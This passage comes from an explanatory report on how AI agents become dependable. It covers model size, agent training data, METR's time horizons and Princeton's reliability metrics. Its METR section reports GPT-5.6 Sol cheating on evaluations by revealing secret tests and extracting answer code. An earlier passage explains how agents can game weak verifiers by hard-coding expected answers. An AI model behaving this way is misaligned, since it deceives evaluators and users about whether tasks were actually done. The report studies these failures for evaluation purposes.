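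| ARC-Easy after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |

The overtrained model won on all eight tasks. The inference budget allowed the 37-million-parameter model about 27 attempts and the 901-million-parameter model one. By the 6ND estimate, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 5. The larger model was the comparison on five tasks, although a model of about 460 million parameters would have matched the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter and had two attempts. Some of the overtrained model's advantage on those tasks may therefore come from the choice of comparison.

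Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that each model gave to the reference answer, without having the models make repeated attempts. Some scores on multiple-choice questions are below the 25% that guessing would give, because the model had to produce the text of the answer rather than pick it from a list. The method is precise and takes little compute, but it only works when one short text counts as correct. An agent can fix a bug in many different ways, and no single reference text covers them all.

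Fine-tuning shifted the optimum slightly back towards larger models, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Overtrained models still scored higher on all three fine-tuning tasks, but on SciQ their advantage shrank from more than five times the larger model's score to about 1.2 times. Companies put their models through much more training of this kind, including reinforcement learning, before anyone uses them as agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain in practice.

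### From short answers to agent runs

The forecasts depend on pass@k, and Zhao points out that its formula relies almost entirely on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that a perfect verifier chooses among them. A coding agent with good tests may come close to having such a verifier, but a customer-service agent usually doesn't. An imperfect verifier lets some wrong results through no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

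On long tasks, repeated sampling may not make up for a model's lower accuracy. Ten attempts can raise the chance of success at most tenfold, while the less accurate model's disadvantage grows with every step. The table assumes 99.9% per-step accuracy for a larger model and 99% for a smaller one, with independent errors, no recovery and a perfect verifier for finished runs.

| Steps in the task | Larger model, one attempt | Smaller model, one attempt | Smaller model, at least one success in ten |
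| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 13.4% | 76.3% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 16.6% |

Beyond about 180 steps, the larger model is the better choice. If the per-step accuracies are closer, at 99% and 98%, the larger model becomes better only beyond about 220 steps, where either option succeeds just 11% of the time. Ten attempts with the smaller model are then better on any task that either option is likely to complete. The choice therefore depends on how much per-step accuracy a developer gives up by training a smaller model for longer. A developer can't work this out from a difference in loss of 0.02 or 0.12, because loss is an average over all tokens, and only some of them determine whether a step is right.

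A model with a tenth of the parameters may also not provide ten agent runs for the compute of one. The 2N estimate leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes attention for both the prompt and the output. Attention compute doesn't shrink in proportion to the parameter count. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but the same number of layers at half the width, so it uses about half as much attention compute for a given context. With long contexts, a smaller model therefore saves less compute than its parameter count suggests.

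Longer training could also make the attempts too similar. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* reports that a model's chance of at least one correct answer in N samples can fall as training with the standard objective continues. Its remedy, limiting the model's confidence, improved mathematical reasoning. A listener at Roberts's talk similarly suggested that heavier training might help with a few attempts but hurt with many. According to the transcript published by Snorkel AI, Roberts answered that every model in the experiment had been fine-tuned the same way, and that the laws don't yet cover how much fine-tuning to do. In the direct comparisons with Chinchilla-optimal models, no winning model used more than about 27 attempts, so those results are weak evidence for what happens with hundreds of attempts.

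Roberts and colleagues left tests on larger models to future work. The coding results of Alazraki and colleagues allow a rough check on real agent tasks, although their models weren't matched for training computation. On the longest coding tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 3 of 79 and the 32-billion-parameter agent completed 18, at about seven times the price per token. If the smaller agent had a 3.8% chance of success on every task, seven independent attempts would give at least one success on 23.7% of tasks, compared with 22.8% for a single run of the larger agent. Differences in difficulty between tasks would lower the 23.7%, to as little as 3.8% if the smaller agent can only ever complete the same three tasks. Even with a perfect verifier, then, seven attempts by the smaller agent would at best do slightly better than one run of the larger agent on these tasks.

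## More training data with the parameter count held fixed

Pretraining text contains few records of an agent calling tools and reacting to the results. Developers therefore train the model on agent work after pretraining, as part of what is called post-training. This can make an agent more dependable without adding parameters, though each task takes more compute if the training leads the model to think longer.

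### How developers make training data for agents

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on its open-weight model of the same name. In one example, about travel planning, an automated agent first built an environment, a program that another agent can act on. The first agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking things up, such as one that lists all hotels in a city.

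The automated agent then wrote a task, a solution and a program that checks solutions, and made the task harder in stages. In the published example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the price of the second day's hotel determines the limits on that day's other spending. Finding such a plan is difficult, but a short program can check one.

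Next, the model in training attempts the task several times, and the program scores each attempt. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the weights. In DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, the training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't change the model.

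Tasks therefore need to be neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek kept only the generated tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team removed coding tasks that were too easy or too hard before training, and allowed up to 200 turns per attempt.

Coding tasks can come from real software. DeepSeek collected problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the changes that fixed those problems. An agent then set up an environment for each problem. DeepSeek kept the environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

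| Kind of task in DeepSeek's training | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 50,275 | real | generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real | existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | generated (1,827 environments) | generated |

### DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same size and more agent training

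DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same architecture as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, except for a new attention mechanism that reads only selected earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes about 946 billion tokens of further pretraining to adapt the model to this change. A preliminary version, V3.2-Exp, combined the new attention mechanism with the old post-training strategy and performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus, so neither the mechanism nor the extra text is likely to explain much of any later improvement. For the final version, DeepSeek's post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, though it covered mathematics and other reasoning as well as agent work.

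DeepSeek didn't publish agent scores for V3.1-Terminus alongside those for V3.2, but it ran a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the data. It took a version of V3.2 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated tasks for general tool use, with thinking turned off. The model's scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test how agents use external software. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. The benchmarks' environments and tools hadn't appeared in training, so what the model learned carried over to new ones.

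The finished model's scores are harder to interpret because it also thinks while it uses tools. DeepSeek tested the same weights with thinking off and on.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairing real software) | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| τ²-bench | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 37.1% | 46.4% |
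| Tool-Decathlon (tasks with many different tools) | 25.6% | 35.2% |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% |

On the last three tests, thinking adds 9 to 12 percentage points. A comparison with an older model that doesn't think would make this gain look like an effect of the training data, even though it disappears when the user turns thinking off. The effects of training data and thinking can't be separated completely, since reinforcement learning also teaches the model to think usefully.

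More training can also teach the model to write too much. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often rechecked its work unnecessarily and ran out of context, although training had included a penalty for length. An experimental variant with a weaker penalty scored 99.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 92.5% for V3.2, but used 27,000 tokens per answer instead of 19,000. Both have the same number of parameters, so part of the apparent gain from training comes from using more tokens at run time.

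Several releases from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, allow a before-and-after comparison. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the first model, M2, has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. According to *ClawEnvKit* (2026), MiniMax trained M2.5, a later version of about the same size, in more than 200,000 environments. DeepSeek's report lists M2 at 30.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 16.0% on Tool-Decathlon. MiniMax reports 57.0% and 46.3% for M2.7 on the same benchmarks.

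These gains are large, but they come from two companies' test set-ups, and set-up alone can change scores a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 51.4% to 67.6% when the scaffold cleared old tool calls from a nearly full context. MiniMax also had M2.7 edit its own scaffold. The M2 series is therefore weaker evidence for the value of data than DeepSeek's smaller experiment.

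### LIMI and its 78 demonstrations

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, argued that a few well-chosen examples can train an agent better than thousands can. They collected 60 tasks from the work of software developers and researchers, and added 18 of the several thousand that they had GPT-5 write from changes to code on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, repeating each until it succeeded. The records of this work averaged 42,400 tokens and included failed steps and corrections. The researchers trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, to imitate these records through supervised fine-tuning, which needs no rewards.

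They tested the result on AgencyBench, ten multi-part tasks such as programming a board game with an increasingly strong computer opponent. The score averages the share of requirements met on the first attempt, the share completed within three rounds and a measure of unused rounds.

| Version of GLM-4.5 | Training examples added | AgencyBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | none | 45.1% |
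| Trained on LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| Trained on another set of coding-agent examples | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| Trained on web-agent examples | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| Trained on CC-Bench records | 260 | 29.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that agent ability comes from careful selection of training data rather than quantity, but they never compared different amounts of the same kind of data, such as 78 and 780 demonstrations. The datasets in the table differ in source, subject and format as well as size. The LIMI demonstrations also came from the command-line program used in the test, and covered the same two kinds of work, software development and research. GLM-4.5 had already been trained for agent work, so the 78 demonstrations may mainly have taught it to use that program well.

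The results on other benchmarks support this narrower reading. The average score on the paper's seven other measures, which cover customer service, code and scientific computing, rose from 42.1% to 45.6% with the command-line program and from 48.7% to 49.7% without it. The score on the retail part of τ²-bench fell from 52.6% to 49.1% without the program. The paper's average of 57.2% includes the three AgencyBench measures, but recalculating it from the individual scores gives 54.0%. The advertised 53.7% improvement over training on 10,000 examples is relative and equals about 26 percentage points on ten tasks.

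LIMI still shows that a small dataset can be very worthwhile for an operator whose tasks closely resemble the examples. Model size still matters in that case. The same training raised GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which is lower than the larger model scored without it.

### New environments help more than repeated attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on different amounts of data. They changed one quantity at a time: the number of environments, the number of tasks, or the number of attempts at each task in each environment. When they increased the number of environments or tasks, they kept the total number of attempts and training updates the same.

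The loss is −ln(p), where p is the success rate on tasks outside the training set. As in the Chinchilla law, each quantity D contributes a term K/D^α, which shrinks faster with extra data when the exponent α is larger. The table gives the exponents for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and a separate estimate for model size. The last column follows from the exponents, since doubling D multiplies its term by 2^−α.

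| What the developer doubles | Exponent | Reduction in its term of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Parameters | 0.30 | 19% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order of the three data exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tested. They claim only the order, not the exact values. The exponent for parameters was estimated from only three model sizes, and the terms can have different starting values, so the table doesn't show that adding environments always helps more than adding parameters.

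Training environments also have to differ in substance. In one comparison, researchers trained agents on 64 coding environments, made either from one software project or from eight. Success on unfamiliar projects was 18.0% with one project and 26.1% with eight. Changing only the starting content of an environment had almost no effect. Adding tasks also had almost no effect when there were few environments.

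Other experiments found that a few environments aren't enough. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 generated environments made the model much worse, probably because it learned their peculiarities, while training on 100 and then 526 made it better. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four benchmarks rose from 18.4% without such training to 38.5% with 1,978 environments, though the gains shrank after 500.

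He et al. mixed generated data with real data and found that the success rate fell 5% below that of training on real data alone at about 9.4 generated environments per real environment, 3.4 generated tasks per real task, or 1.4 generated attempts per real attempt. Their explanation is that an interpreter checks every action in an environment made of code, whereas attempts sampled from a model repeat that model's mistakes. An environment costs about $4.10, compared with $0.18 for a task. Adding a real software project with working tests may cost over $40, and at that price new environments would no longer give the best return.

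He and colleagues tested their advice on dividing a budget by training the 14-billion-parameter model with three different splits of the same total. The version with many environments and tasks succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the one that used most of its budget on repeated attempts. Their formula for larger budgets is less convincing than these results. Its condition for the best split implies that repeated attempts, which have the smallest exponent, should grow fastest, but the published recipe makes them grow slowest.

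Agent training can also make up for a large difference in size. In *AgenticQwen* (2026), it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on several tool-use benchmarks from 23.8 to 47.4, close to the score of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that hadn't received the same training. Size still matters when the training recipe stays the same. In *EnvACE* (2026), the τ²-bench average was 15.3% with 1.7 billion parameters and 36.7% with 8 billion. A developer with enough money therefore has reason to pay for both agent training and a larger model.

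### Higher success, consistency and recovery from errors

An agent's average success rate can rise because it solves new tasks or because it more often solves tasks it used to solve only sometimes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can produce, but not consistently. Reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent, though the gap doesn't limit how much training can improve the model.

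*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as both got more attempts, with three training algorithms and several models. This suggests that training did more than make the agents succeed more often at tasks they could already solve. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) found a similar benefit from adding generated records of agent work before reinforcement learning, which raised pass@k (the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts) on τ²-bench.

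Neither result shows that an agent will succeed every time. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) measures the consistency of a model trained on demonstrations to plan actions for embodied agents, such as robots. On one test set, the model's average success rate was 85.4%, but it passed all ten attempts on only 61.0% of tasks. It passed some attempts on another 36.0% and none on the remaining 3.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would have passed all ten on just 21% of tasks, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. On a second set, it averaged 91.4% and passed all ten attempts on 76.3% of tasks. Reinforcement learning has the clearest chance to improve consistency on the tasks with mixed results.

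DeepSeek reports average success but not pass^k, so its results don't show how much more consistent V3.2 became. They also don't show whether it can complete longer tasks, because DeepSeek doesn't break its agent scores down by task length. *LIMI* labels its τ²-bench scores "Pass 4" but defines this as the fraction of four runs that succeed, which would be an average rather than pass^4.

Some developers train models specifically to handle faults. Training in fault-free environments gives a model little practice with faulty tools, and an agent that handles a fault badly may make further mistakes through self-conditioning. Meituan trained its 560-billion-parameter model LongCat in more than 10,000 environments across over 20 subjects. It added disturbances modelled on real ones, mild at first and gradually more severe, and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* credits this with better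 performance under imperfect conditions.

Another method trains a model to choose equivalent actions when the same tools appear under a different interface. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss but still bases the reward on correct tool calls. If consistency alone earned a reward, a model could get it by making the same wrong call under every interface.

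The same danger exists wherever a program scores the work. If a test tries only one input, an agent can pass by writing code that returns the expected answer for only that input. A verifier that accepts this code lets through one bad result at run time, but in training it makes the trick more common in all later work. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* acknowledges that the tests attached to real code changes may not fully cover the problem, and MiniMax has a model compare each task description with its tests and fill in missing information.

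Testing a model in environments not used in training is a partial safeguard, because a trick that gets past one checking program may not get past another. DeepSeek's model improved on unfamiliar tools, so it had probably not learned only to exploit the checks in its training tasks. The same tricks could still work, however, on a benchmark whose checks have similar gaps.

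## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures how the success rates of leading models change with the length of the task. Its results show how quickly agents have become able to complete longer tasks, and how much shorter tasks have to be for agents to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, so the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

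The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a person about 30 hours, and a program scores every result. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

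Each model normally makes six independent attempts at every task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 at 50% success and 4 at 80%. Each doubling of the task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by b. Since the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, the 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. This gap depends only on b, and it is wider the more slowly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

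METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the estimate. If the scoring programs for 2% of the tasks rejected correct results, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite, 1.0, with the larger 1.1. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The table shows some results from both suites.

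| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 4 min | |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.0 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | upper limit over 20 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | at least 16 h | |

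The GPT-4 value is from Nguyen and Fithian, and the values for o3 and GPT-5 are from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, which cites METR's report on GPT-5. METR gives the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two rows for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The row for Opus 4.6 is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

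The 50% horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With the new suite, METR found that it had doubled every 196 days over the whole series and every 89 days since 2024.

Estimates for the newest models are the least certain, because the suite has few tasks hard enough for them. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach that limit. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

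The human timings also add uncertainty, much more to any single horizon than to the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the timings handled in different ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

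Mythos Preview, in May 2026, was the last model METR added to the 1.1 series. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR tested the model on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, METR published a new version of the measurement in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

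### The gap between 50% and 80%

Opus 4.5 had more than twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5 on the first suite, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, at 27 minutes instead of 25. By this measure, a user who could accept failure half the time would have gained a great deal from the newer model, while one who needed success four times in five would have gained almost nothing.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, and a user who needs 80% success has to wait longer than one who accepts 50% for agents to handle tasks of the same length. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which is about 10 months of progress at the rate since 2024, or 22 months at the rate since 2019.

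Ord proposed a simple model that predicts how large the gap should be. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that the task contains. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/T)

Ord's model is the p^t law with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is again about a third of the 50% horizon, T (0.32T), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of T.

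| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

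All four models fall short of the predicted 80% horizon, and Opus 4.5 falls short by the most. The difference would be larger at 99%, where Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about four minutes and METR's logistic curve, if extended that far, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, but they show that an operator can learn little from a 50% horizon about which tasks are safe to leave to an agent.

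### Why success falls off sooner than the model predicts

Part of the shortfall for Opus 4.5 may be chance. METR estimates b separately for each model, and b determines the ratio between the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one b for all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. A shared b gives every model the same ratio, so differences such as that between 0.22 and 0.09 may partly reflect noise. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is almost seven times as long as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, which also suggests that 27 minutes was unusually low, although the suite changed in between.

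The 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks are all about equally hard for AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. If success hardly changes across this range, no particular length within it marks the point where a model stops being dependable.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain why all the ratios are below 0.32, but chance doesn't. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks suit the model and have a half-life of 20 hours, while the other half have a half-life of one hour. Across the whole set, the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 15 minutes and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes. The ratio is 0.21 because the model often fails the harder tasks even when they are short.

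METR's results show large differences of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all models, when a model attempted a task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be only about 60% if each attempt succeeded independently with the probability predicted from the task's length.

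The failure rate may also decline during a task. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis used a Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter κ to Ord's model. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agent costs, reports that Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.32^(1/κ), or 0.15 to 0.28 for those values. The ratios for o3 and GPT-5 fall within that range, but the ratio for Opus 4.5 would require a κ of about 0.48.

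In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this correction. Agents do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This is bad news for anyone who wants a dependable agent, because agents are dependable only on tasks shorter than that horizon.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve as a failure rate that falls as each task goes on, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success curves can't show which of the two is responsible. The difference matters to operators, who can give nearly hopeless tasks to a person but should respond to early failures by checking the agent's first steps especially carefully.

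Kwa and colleagues see recovery from mistakes as one of the main reasons for longer horizons. Such recovery fits Ord's model if the hazard rate counts only mistakes that the agent never repairs. The model's assumption that this rate is constant is harder to defend, but it is still useful for a first estimate when only the 50% horizon is available.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

The scoring programs can also accept results obtained by cheating. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and it extracted source code that described the expected answer to another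 task.

The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard the attempts | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | more than 270 h | |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest value is nearly seven working weeks, while the lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it left METR without data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

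METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR believed that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

For a user, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three. Code that passes the tests without doing the task is a failure, and it is worse than code that visibly doesn't work because it doesn't trigger another attempt. The figure can understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. It can also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

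METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. An operator might therefore get the same model to cheat less by changing its instructions, at almost no cost. METR's three figures don't test this, because they come from scoring the same runs under different rules.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even without cheating, success on METR's tasks overstates how dependable an agent would be in most jobs. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

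OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The figures in March were 23% and 13%. If the hazard were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21% rather than 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

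Success declines slowly on long tasks, but it is also low on short ones. If three and six hours are typical of OpenAI's two groups, a logistic curve through the October figures reaches 80% success at about 17 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes for Google.

Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work, and compares these figures with 80% horizons that are 33 to 41 times as long. Those longer horizons are extrapolated from another index of model ability, not measured by METR. The two scales also use different people as the standard. METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster, so 16 minutes for the expert could correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. That is close to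 METR's 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, though Naam reads this value from the chart as four hours. METR's 80% horizon may therefore be a poor guide to how much of an expert's work an operator can hand over.

### Which investments lengthened the horizons

Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, developers increased model size, training data, reinforcement learning and the computation that models use while they work. METR's series records the combined effect. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use. Each of these changes in behavior could have come from more than one of the increases. In the running-sum experiment, for example, both larger size and longer thinking allowed models to complete more steps.

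METR also lets run-time conditions vary. It chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and checks that the model had enough tokens. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but part of a newer model's longer horizon may come from a better scaffold or more thinking.

*The Half-Life Tax* claims that larger models fail at a lower rate but that their κ isn't systematically different. If that is right, greater size lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor and doesn't narrow the gap between them. However, the models in METR's data also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. A forum post called *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This prediction assumes that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused much of the recent acceleration,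 but developers also gave their models more time to think during the same period.

Separating these causes would require measuring time horizons for models that differ in only one respect, such as the same weights with thinking on and off, or two model sizes trained on the same data.

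## Two years of frontier models in Princeton's reliability tests

METR's time horizons grew many times over between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, but they depend only on how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They measured accuracy and also whether repeated runs agree, whether small changes to a task hurt the agent's performance, and whether its confidence predicts its success. They found that accuracy had improved much faster than these other qualities.

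### Four dimensions and how to score them

The researchers compared reliability practices in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and found four shared concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system gives warning of its likely failures) and safety, which here means only that failures do limited harm. They divided these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

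Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60%. If one always solves the same six tasks out of ten, its outcome consistency is 1. If the other solves every task in three runs out of five, its outcome consistency is 0.04. Three more consistency metrics compare the kinds of actions an agent takes on different runs, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses.

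Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers calculated it separately for faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions.

For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures:

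discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence / all pairs of one success and one failure

If an agent gives confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 60 to three tasks it completes and 70 and 50 to two it fails, the success has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of one success and one failure, so discrimination is 0.83. Random ratings would give about 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but a user can't tell from its ratings which results to check. A third metric, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it rises with both calibration and discrimination.

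The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based metric. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

### The tests

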